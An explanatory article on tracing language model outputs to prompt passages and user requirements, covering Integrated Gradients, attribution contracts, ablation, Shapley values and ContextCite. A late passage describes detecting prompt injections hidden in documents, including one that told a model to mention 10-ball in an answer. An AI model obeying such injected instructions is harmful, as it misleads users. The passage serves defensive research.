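# Tracing language model outputs back to their inputs and to user requirements

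## What it means to trace an output to its source

Tracing a language model's output means connecting part of it, such as a sentence or a line of code, with the question, documents in the prompt, or stated user requirements it is based on. For example, a reader of a summary may want to know whether a figure came from the attached report, and a programmer may want to know which line of a generated program handles which request. Finding the training data that shaped an answer and detecting which model wrote a piece of code are separate problems with their own methods.

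A small example contains most of the difficulty. North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Code Gradients*, asked CodeLlama, a code-writing model from Meta, for a method that generates a string, and listed three requirements:

- six characters long
- at least one number
- a repeated character

CodeLlama's answer, lightly tidied, was this Python function:

```python
def generate():
    while True:
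        pool = string.ascii_letters + string.digits
        s = ''.join(random.choice(pool) for _ in range(6))
        if any(s.count(c) > 1 for c in s):
            return s
```

(The published version has a space between the quotation marks before `join`, which would make the string eleven characters long. It is presumably a misprint.)

The function draws six characters at random from the letters and digits and looks for a character that occurs twice. If it finds one, it returns the string; otherwise it starts over. Every string it returns therefore has the right length and a repeated character. But no line checks for the required digit, and about 41% of the returned strings don't contain one.

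Someone who asks where this code came from could have any of four claims in mind:

1. A phrase influenced the code. For instance, the words "at least one number" changed what the model wrote.
2. A source supports a statement. If the model adds that `string.digits` holds the characters 0 to 9, Python's documentation bears this out.
3. The code satisfies a requirement. Every string it returns contains a number, say, which is false.
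4. A record shows what happened. A log might show that the model ran the function twenty times before handing it over.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A phrase in the prompt influenced the output if the model would have written something different without it. We can test this by deleting the phrase about numbers and prompting the model again. If `string.digits` drops out of the pool, the requirement influenced the code, even though the code fails to meet it. That is a natural interpretation of this function, but reading the code cannot confirm it, because code for random strings often uses letters and digits anyway. North and colleagues measured influence with gradients and found the weakest signal of the three at this phrase, but a weak signal does not rule out some influence.

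A requirement can also go unmet for reasons that have little to do with how much weight it carried. One task in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) required CSS Modules, a way of styling web pages that needs an external file, but also required all output to fit in a single file, so no program could meet both requirements. In other cases from the study, the code followed the model's usual pattern, such as writing styles inline, despite an explicit instruction to do something else.

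The opposite case, in which code satisfies a requirement whose wording did not influence it, is easier to establish, because an experimenter can leave the requirement out of the prompt. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) did this in *DevIntent* with 49 small programming problems, then tested the code for the missing requirements. One prompt asked for the prime factors of an integer but didn't say to return them in ascending order. All five solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all five from GPT-4.1 did so, since the standard way of factoring a number finds the small factors first. Another prompt asked for the unique elements of a list and left out the same requirement. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden test for ascending order. The original problems are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but that influence would come from the training data, not the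 prompt.

The prime-factor case has parallels in other tasks. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, each leaving out half of a list of plausible requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the outputs satisfied an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, so the exact share will have changed. The breakdown by type of requirement is more useful. The models met 70.7% of omitted requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply under some condition, such as a warning about the weather. Models often do what most users want without being told, so a low influence score on a common requirement is poor evidence of a fault, and the person judging the code still has to test it.

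Support, by contrast, is a relation between a statement and a source, and doesn't involve the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that researchers had been using the word "attribution" for two things. Contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced the output. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, whether or not the model ever had access to it. The paper's running example is a question about the diameter of the moon, with the answer 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy fact sheet can confirm the number without explaining why the model produced it. Conversely, methods that look for influential training documents sometimes flag texts that are irrelevant to the answer's content. The paper discusses influence in terms of training data, but the same distinction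 applies to documents in a prompt.

Some requirements concern how the work is done and leave no mark on the product. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes two agents that fix the same bug and pass the same tests, though only one reproduced the bug before changing anything, as the developer had asked. A reviewer can't tell which one did so from the finished code and needs the agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The trajectory can show that a test ran and when, but not that the test was a good one. A test that ran the string function once would get a string with a digit in it about 59% of the time, and the log would then show a success.

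### How a model writes a response

Most methods for measuring influence rely on how language models generate text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then assigns new probabilities based on the prompt and the added token, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

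The probability of a whole response follows directly. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. Then, as Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, sets it out,

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, each calculated given the prompt and every token before it. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 (invented numbers), its probability is 0.36. If we delete a phrase from the prompt and feed the same three tokens back in, the probabilities might become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The product then falls to 0.072, a fifth of what it was, entirely because of the second token. This drop is a crude attribution score for the deleted phrase. The probability of a long response is tiny, so researchers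 add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. In this example, the sum of the natural logarithms drops by about 1.6.

That calculation didn't require generating new text, which varies from run to run. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same specification in three separate sessions for each of 20 programming tasks. With comments stripped out, the programs had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical text. So if someone deletes a phrase, asks again and gets different code, the difference proves little by itself, because the code would probably have changed even with the phrase in place. Whether the code meets a given requirement may vary less than its wording. Haing and colleagues found that for 45 of the 47 problems on which Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test at least once, either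 all of its passing solutions broke a hidden requirement or none did, though they drew only five solutions per problem.

In the formula, each token the model writes becomes an input for every later token, which makes tracing harder. The tokens written so far, called the generated prefix, often predict the next token better than the prompt does. Once the text of the string function has reached `string.ascii_letters +`, `string.digits` is an easy guess, with or without a phrase about numbers in the prompt. But that phrase may be the reason the model wrote the plus sign. If so, the phrase influenced `digits` through the plus sign, and a score computed for `digits` alone could attribute it mostly to the plus sign.

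How much an analyst can measure depends on their access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and compute every probability in the formula. They can also inspect the model's internal states and its gradients, which measure how much an output would change under a tiny change to an input. Other models are available only through an interface that takes text and returns text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. North and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient method cannot work through such an interface. An analyst can still delete a phrase from the input and query the model again, but this takes many requests.

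### Requirements and trace links

A requirement is a statement of what the software must do or a constraint it must satisfy. It may be a numbered clause in a formal specification or half a sentence in a chat message, and one sentence can contain several. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to change files in one directory only, to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and to add a regression test before reporting that the work is done. Each part needs a different check. Anyone tracing requirements must therefore first separate them, which North and colleagues did by hand.

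A trace link connects a requirement to the code that implements it. *R2Code* (2026) describes the usual form, which links free-text documents to code elements. In the string function, "six characters long" links to `range(6)`, and "a repeated character" links to the line that counts characters. The phrase "at least one number" could link to `string.digits`, the only part of the code related to numbers. That link would be reasonable even though the code fails the requirement, so a reviewer still has to check the linked code.

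Developers can record links while they write the code or infer them afterwards, a process called link recovery. *TraceLLM* (2026) distinguishes between creating links, maintaining them as the software changes, and checking whether they are correct. Maintenance matters because code can change after it is linked. If a later edit changes `range(6)` to `range(8)`, the link from "six characters long" still points to the right line, but that line no longer meets the requirement.

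### Two older fields

The methods come from two research traditions that had little to do with each other. Feature attribution was developed around classifiers, models that take one input, such as a photograph, and return a score for each possible label. The analyst picks a label and measures how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, contributed to its score. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method from 2017, assigns each part a number. These numbers add up to the difference between the model's score for the real input and its score for a blank baseline, provided the model behaves smoothly enough between the two. The problem is well posed because there is one input and one score to explain. A language model that writes a 200-token function makes 200 predictions, each from a slightly longer input, and Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the analyst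 specifies which of these predictions to explain and which tokens may receive credit.

Requirements traceability is an older idea from software engineering. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gives the standard definition, which is the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards, from the requirement to the design, the code and eventually the running system, and backwards, from any of these to the requirement and its origin. Tracing backwards catches code that nobody asked for, which tests tend to miss. Panda planted unrequested functions and imports in generated programs, and the programs still passed all their functional tests.

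Some industries require this kind of tracing. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, each safety requirement must refer to its source one level up, to the requirements derived from it one level down or its realization in the design, and to the specification for verifying it. Chonnad, Litovtchenko and Bhardwaj quote this rule, from the standard's section on managing safety requirements, in *Traceability Of Functional Safety Requirements In Automotive IP And SoCs*. Because the rule requires separate references to the design and to the verification, pointing to the relevant line does not count as evidence that the line works. For the string function, the verification might generate a thousand strings and check each for a digit. Even ten strings would expose the fault about 199 times in 200.

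Gotel and Finkelstein conducted a year-long study with more than 100 practitioners and also reviewed over 100 tools. Most of the tools followed a requirement after it had entered the specification, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability arose earlier, while people's wishes were being turned into written requirements and nobody kept track of how. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the specification, and the steps that lead to it are likewise untracked. The developer who wanted a sorted list and never said so had a requirement, but nobody can find it with a trace that begins at the prompt.

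## Deciding which question the scores answer

A model's own words become part of its input, so the question of which input caused the next word has more than one answer. Nguyen shows this with the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, which the model answers with *Le chien est noir.* The words *Le chien est* helped the model predict *noir*, because a masculine adjective often follows them, but the meaning of *noir* comes from the English word *black*. Both were in the input when the model wrote *noir*, and the same attribution method can give most of the credit to either, depending on how we set it up.

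Nguyen calls such a setup an attribution contract. It consists of five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE:

1. The score is the number that the method divides among the units, such as a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability.
2. The conditioning is whatever the analyst holds fixed. A token held fixed stays in the input at its real value and still affects the prediction, but the method doesn't vary it and gives it no credit.
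3. The output is what the analyst wants to explain, which may be one token, a phrase or the whole response.
4. The process is the way the model generates text, for instance one token at a time from left to right.
5. The eligible units are the parts of the input that may receive credit.

For the translation, Nguyen compares three contracts:

| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Eligible units |
|---|---|---|---|
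| Next-token | log-probability of *noir* | nothing | the prompt and *Le chien est* |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of *noir* | *Le chien est* | the prompt |
| Span-level | log-probability of *Le chien est noir* | the French sentence | the prompt |

The next-token contract assigns most of the credit to *Le chien est*, while the prompt-conditioned contract assigns most of it to *black*. Both results are correct, but only the prompt-conditioned one helps someone who wants to know which English word *noir* translates.

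The span-level contract covers the whole sentence, so it includes the influence of *dog* on *chien*, which an explanation of *noir* alone leaves out. Similarly, in the string function, a joint score for the plus sign and `string.digits` would include any influence that "at least one number" had through the plus sign.

### Integrated Gradients by hand

Nguyen uses the same attribution method, Integrated Gradients, for all three contracts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to fix a problem with plain gradients, which give only the slope at the real input. Suppose a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the function from 0 to 1, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and x gets no credit for the rise.

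Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the real input. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. If F is the score, x the real input and x′ the baseline, the attribution score of unit i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is exactly how much the function rose. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. For any number of units,

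IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Two small functions of a and b show how the method divides credit. In both cases the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

For f = 2a + 3b, the slope is always 2 in the direction of a and 3 in the direction of b, so the scores are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0).

For f = ab, the slope in the direction of a equals b, which is α at each point of the path. α averages ½ between 0 and 1, so a scores ½. By symmetry b also scores ½, and the sum is 1, as it should be. But setting either a or b to zero takes f from 1 to 0, so a score of ½ doesn't mean that half the output would remain without a.

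Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method scores every number in the list and adds up the scores for each token. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline of all zeros. They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, usually 20 to 300 of them, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′). If they don't, the analyst should use more points.

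Holding a token fixed amounts to giving it its real value in the baseline too, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the token's score are both zero. Let f = 4ab + 3c, where a and c are words in the prompt and b is a word the model has already written. With all three eligible, a scores 2, b scores 2 and c scores 3, so c is the more important prompt word. With b held at 1, a scores 4 and c still scores 3, so a is now the more important prompt word.

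Nguyen describes the prefix's credit as redistributed among the prompt tokens. That happens here because a and b interact. In f = 2a + 3b, they don't interact, so if we hold b fixed, a's score stays at 2 and the total falls from 5 to 2. Someone who reports only percentages will see a's share rise from 40% to 100% and may conclude that a has become more important, though its score hasn't changed.

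Nguyen also argues that methods which seem to disagree are often answering different questions. This is true in many cases, but methods that share a contract can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all the orders in which units could be added, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. A report of attribution scores should therefore name the method and the baseline as well as the five choices.

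### The choice of score

A model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion depends on all the logits together, and adding the same amount to each of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose *noir* and *blanc* are the only plausible next words, and some word in the prompt raises both their logits by 3. That word deserves a lot of credit for the logit of *noir* but almost none for its log-probability, since *blanc* gained just as much. An analyst who wants to know why the model wrote *noir* and not *blanc* can instead score the difference between the two logits. With Integrated Gradients, a unit's score for that difference is its score for the *noir* logit minus its score for the *blanc* logit.

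Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer three scores that explain different aspects of a single prediction: the logit of one chosen token, the shape of the whole probability distribution over next tokens, and the model's confidence, meaning how sharply peaked that distribution is. They had a Llama 3.2 model translate lines from Dante's *Inferno*. For *mondo* the model strongly favored "world", so it made sense to explain that token's logit. For a phrase with no word-by-word equivalent, the probability was spread over many possible wordings. Explaining the logit of just one of them would have been arbitrary, so they scored the whole distribution and could trace the prediction to several words of the Italian phrase.

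### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The model's answers were at most 16 tokens long. When every token was eligible, Integrated Gradients gave 29% of the attribution mass, or total credit, to the generated prefix, 25% to the user's question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The other 36% went to the tokens that mark the start of the text and the turns of the conversation, which have no content. Including or excluding these markers therefore changes the shares substantially. Of the credit given to the words of the question and the system prompt, the question received 71%.

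Holding the prefix fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the prompt and the prefix contributed separately, as a and b do in 2a + 3b, the order would not have changed. Scoring the logit instead of the log-probability changed the ranking slightly more, with a correlation of 0.57. A software default can easily decide which of the two is scored, and a reader who sees only a heat map cannot tell which one the analyst used.

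These correlations don't measure how often the most important word changed. A rank correlation also counts the order of the unimportant tokens, many of which probably have scores so close to zero that small errors can reorder them. The experiments covered only one attribution method, with short answers and small models. They show that the choices can matter a great deal, but the exact figures may not hold for a large model that writes a whole program.

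The length of the answer probably matters most for the prefix's share. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, tracked this share token by token in Qwen3-4B as it answered trivia questions. They measured influence through features inside the model rather than with Integrated Gradients. The prompt dominated at first, but the generated text caught up around the 25th token and led by about 55% to 45% by the 30th. The prompts were bare questions, so a long prompt might hold its lead longer. Still, in a function of 200 tokens, the prefix could easily account for far more than 29%.

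### The self-attribution fallacy

The prefix receives so much of the credit that its scores are easy to misread. Nguyen gives the example of a summary that mentions something absent from the source document. Suppose a summary of a company report names a director whom the report never mentions. An analyst runs Integrated Gradients on the name, allowing both the report and the summary so far to receive credit. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the name, and little goes to the report. The analyst concludes that the report had nothing to do with the error and that the model made up the name from its own text.

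Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, which means using credit given to the generated prefix to answer a question about the prompt. The scores do show which tokens helped predict the name. After "according to the director," a name is likely whatever the report contains. But the analyst wanted to know which part of the report led to the false name. Nguyen recommends a different contract for that question, in which only the report is eligible for credit, the summary up to the name stays fixed, and the score is the log-probability of the entire name. A high score for a passage, such as one about a different company's director, would then suggest the source of the confusion.

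Including the entire name helps because its tokens aren't equally informative. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied model responses where annotators had marked every unsupported token. The first token of an unsupported passage was much easier to detect than the later ones, and the model also tended to be less certain when writing it. This makes sense for a name, because once the model has written a first name, a matching surname may follow almost automatically. An explanation of the surname alone will then point back to the first name.

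However, Nguyen's contract holds the earlier summary fixed, so it measures only the report's direct influence on the name. If a passage in the report led the model to write "according to the director", and those words then led to the name, the contract does not count the passage's indirect influence. The analyst can extend the span to include those words, or use a method that passes influence back through the generated tokens, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) do in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

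A high share for the prefix can still be a useful warning sign if the analyst knows what share is normal. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divided each prediction of an English–French translation model between the English sentence and the French text so far. The English sentence's share fell as the translation grew, even when nothing was wrong. But it was much lower at every position when they made the model continue from the opening of an unrelated French sentence, even if that opening was a single token. In the summary example, the analyst could compare the false name with correct names at similar positions in other summaries. If the report's share is unusually low for the false name, the model was probably relying too much on its own text.

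### Models that don't write from left to right

The contracts so far assume that each token depends only on those before it. But a diffusion language model typically starts with the whole response masked and fills it in over many passes, in no fixed order. Nguyen imagines one completing "The capital of France is" with "city" at an early stage and "Paris" at the end. We could ask what led to "city" at the early stage, which stage fixed the answer as "Paris", or which words in the prompt account for "Paris". The second question assigns credit to stages rather than tokens.

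*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) adapts Integrated Gradients to a diffusion language model. At each of 64 passes, the baseline masks the prompt but keeps the tokens generated so far, so all the credit goes to the prompt. Aswal and Hudelot used this method to study why the model failed some multi-step logic puzzles. For each word in the prompt, they subtracted its score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The two answers were otherwise worded identically, so the subtraction removes the credit a word gets for making either answer likely. When the model solved a puzzle, the words that favored the right answer were mostly in the facts that prove it, well above chance.

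The timing of the measurement also affects the result. In another of Aswal and Hudelot's tasks, the prompt received no credit in 22.3% of passes, mostly early ones, before the model had committed to any answer. They left these passes out when they calculated at which layers the prompt had its influence. An analyst who averages over passes should say which ones the average includes.

### When the scores don't add up

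OLMoE's design breaks completeness. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, so some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch experts. The output can then jump, and a jump has no slope for the method to add up. The proof of completeness by Sundararajan and colleagues requires a function without jumps.

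For example, a function that equals x below 0.5 and x + 1 from 0.5 upwards rises by 2 between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of only 1. Using more points doesn't recover the missing 1, because it is the jump itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* that, in general, the total change equals the integral of the slopes plus the sum of the jumps.

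Nguyen found that the missing amount, called the residual, shrinks if the analyst freezes the routing by using the real input's experts along the entire path. But freezing also changes what the scores explain. In the simple case, it makes the function x + 1 everywhere, so the function rises from 1 to 2, the score of 1 accounts for the whole rise, and the residual is zero. The real function still rises by 2. A small residual under frozen routing therefore shows that the scores are accurate for a model that can't switch experts, and an analyst who freezes the routing should list it among the things held fixed.

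Xu and colleagues measured how much such jumps matter in two larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They replaced experts in two or three layers and used gradients to predict how the gap between two answers' logits would change. The average error was 0.055 for Qwen and 0.122 for Gemma. When they froze the routing, so that later layers kept their original experts, the error fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. Calculating the gradients at 20 points instead of five made almost no difference. With frozen routing, the replacements had about 91% and 93% of their usual average effect, which suggests that freezing often distorts the total less than in the simple case. However, they changed experts at only one position in the text, and moving every prompt token towards a baseline of zeros is a much bigger change.

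Xu and colleagues also developed a correction that estimates the effect of the switches. It reduced the error by 22% to 63%, depending on the model and the set of questions, but it currently takes more computation than making each replacement and running the model. Deleting a word from a prompt and running the model again also measures the word's effect directly, including any change of experts that the deletion causes.

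## Removing parts of the input and measuring the change

Ablation measures how much less likely a response would have been if part of the input had been missing. It requires no gradients, and anyone can repeat a single measurement by hand. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the input into units, such as sentences, documents or separate requirements.
2. Generate a response from the complete input and save it.
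3. Remove one or more units from the input.
4. Feed in the shortened input followed by the saved response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other units removed, then convert the changes into a score for each unit.

Step 4 is quick. The response already exists, so the model can process all of its tokens at once, in a single forward pass.

To explain one sentence of a response, an analyst scores only that sentence and leaves the earlier ones in place. This can miss indirect influence, as with the false name in the company summary. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A document that states the year of birth may get no credit for the age, because the first sentence already implies it.

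### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes each unit by itself. The score of unit i is

log p(response | all units) − log p(response | all units except i)

With n units, this takes n + 1 forward passes. That is little compute for a request with five requirements, but a lot for TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

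Leave-one-out also fails when two sources contain the same information. Suppose two documents both give the diameter of the moon, and the model's answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither document and 0.9 with either or both. These numbers are invented, and we use plain probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. If we remove either document, the other still supplies the diameter, and the probability stays at 0.9. Each document scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although together they raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

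The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by adding units one at a time and averaging each unit's effect over all possible orders:

| Order | Effect of document A | Effect of document B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In general, if N is the set of all n units and f(S) is the probability of the response when only the units in S are present, the Shapley value of unit i is

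φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. With two documents, S is either empty or contains the other document, and each case has a weight of ½. Each document therefore scores ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4. The values always add up to f(N) − f(∅), the total effect of the units, which is 0.8 here.

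A Shapley value can't show whether two sources duplicate or complete each other. Suppose the answer needs both documents, so its probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever document is added second gets the whole 0.8, so each document again averages 0.4. Leave-one-out gives each document 0.8 in this case and 0 when they duplicate each other, so reporting both kinds of score helps tell the two cases apart.

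The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the formula requires f for every subset, and n units have 2ⁿ subsets. That is about a million for 20 units and more than 10²⁹ for 98, so practical methods have to use a small sample of subsets.

### ContextCite

ContextCite is the usual starting point for attributing a response to passages in the prompt, and later methods compare themselves with it. It samples random subsets and fits a surrogate model to the results:

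1. Create a random mask that keeps or removes each source with probability ½. The sources are usually sentences.
2. Remove the masked sources and calculate p, the probability of the original response.
3. Convert p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. After repeating this for a few dozen masks, fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the mask.
5. Use the weight of each source in the linear model as its attribution score.

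The logit in step 3 converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, so a linear model fitted to logits can't predict an impossible probability. It is a different quantity from the logits that a language model computes for its vocabulary. In the example of the two documents about the moon, a linear model fitted directly to the probabilities starts from 0.3 with neither document and adds 0.4 for each one present, so it predicts a probability of 1.1 with both. Fitting the logits instead gives each document a weight of about 2.2, and the predictions convert back to probabilities of 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both. The true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The predictions are still inaccurate because adding up weights cannot express that either document is enough on its own.

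Step 4 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. LASSO suits the problem because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sources were usually relevant to a given sentence. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the sentence's probability by a factor of two or more. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same recipe to single tokens, notes that LASSO can produce a good surrogate from fewer ablations than there are sources. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 ablations were enough for a 98-sentence text. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Going from 100 sentences to 10,000 would roughly double the ablations needed if the number of relevant sentences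 stayed the same.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same set can be used for every sentence of the response.

The ContextCite paper tests its method mainly on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a single article, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarize. The paper measures the quality of the source scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is how much removing the k highest-scoring sources lowers the response's log-probability. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effects of random ablations. It is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the sources each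 ablation keeps and the response's actual probability under that ablation.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning, and more ablations sometimes improved it further. Attention scores, which use the weights a model gives to earlier tokens, came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also beat Kernel SHAP, by the widest margin when there were few ablations. Kernel SHAP fits a similar linear model but weights the masks so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

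The results hold up on somewhat newer models. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite on the same three datasets, using Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. ContextCite had the highest LDS of four methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset. However, they note that the LDS favors ContextCite because it tests the kind of prediction ContextCite learns to make.

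Splitting the text into single words works less well than splitting it into sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower LDS values for words, probably because a statement depends on more words than sentences and because words depend strongly on each other. Whole requirements are therefore likely to be safer units than words for a coding request.

A linear surrogate is also likely to be inaccurate when many sources repeat a fact. If five sentences all give the moon's diameter, a random mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five. A set of 32 masks has a 36% chance of containing no mask that does so, and the surrogate would then score all five sentences as irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some ablations out of the fit and checking how well the surrogate predicts them. This catches many failures of linearity, but a small held-out set might also contain no mask that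 removes all five. An analyst who suspects duplicates can remove them as one unit.

### Checking statements, pruning text and finding attacks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the scores, the first of which was checking answers. They showed the model only the highest-scoring sources for its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the model separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than when it saw the whole text. Ablation identifies the sources that influenced the answer, and the second prompt is used to check whether those sources support it. *SelfCite* (2025) uses ablation as a reward for training models to cite.

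The second use was pruning. After the model's first answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring sources and had the model answer again, which improved the answers on both datasets. They explain that pruning can help when the model found the right passage but irrelevant text distracted it. High-scoring sources are the ones that led to the first answer, right or wrong, so if the model relied on the wrong passage, pruning keeps that passage and doesn't correct the mistake.

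The third use was finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document. According to the paper's main text, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, but the detailed results are more mixed. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked it first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, the share was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 that an algorithm had optimized.

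In one miss, a hidden instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a 9-ball champion. The answer still drew mostly on the real article, and another sentence scored higher than the injected instruction. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester's suicide. The model refused even without the attack, so the attribution was correct although it counted as a miss.

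### Improvements since ContextCite

Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation required. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing conversations with many turns, reports 64 forward passes over the conversation for each use of ContextCite, compared with one for scores based on attention. AttriBoT (2025) approximates leave-one-out with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists AttriBoT's three shortcuts: it reuses stored computations for unchanged text, scores large blocks before the pieces inside them, and uses a smaller model in place of the large one. TracLLM (2025) targets long inputs by searching for the important passages instead of scoring everything equally.

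Trinh and colleagues compared these methods, and the best one depended on the measure. Removing AttriBoT's top choice caused the largest drop in log-probability in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, and removing ContextCite's did in the other three. But TracLLM was usually best in a test of accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages. Trinh and colleagues measured how much the passages improved the models' accuracy, then kept only a method's highest-scoring passages or removed only those.

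On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone recovered the whole improvement, while ContextCite's top three recovered 78%. Removing TracLLM's three lost only 44% of the improvement, presumably because the other passages contained some of the same information. TracLLM is therefore worth considering for finding a short set of passages that is enough to answer from. ContextCite remains a good choice for predicting what happens when a given set of sources is missing.

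Liaw and colleagues developed a way to estimate every leave-one-out value with a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with prompt length. They give each unit a setting from 0, where it is fully present, to 1, where the model's attention ignores it completely. A unit's leave-one-out value is the output when its setting is 1 and all others are 0.

The gradient at 0 shows how the output starts to change as each dial turns, and one backward calculation gives it for all units. But extending that slope in a straight line to 1 can give a very inaccurate estimate, because the effect may speed up or level off along the way. The method corrects for this with higher-order derivatives. There are far too many to calculate separately, so it estimates the relevant ones from random combinations of dials. It evaluates units directly when their estimates look too uncertain.

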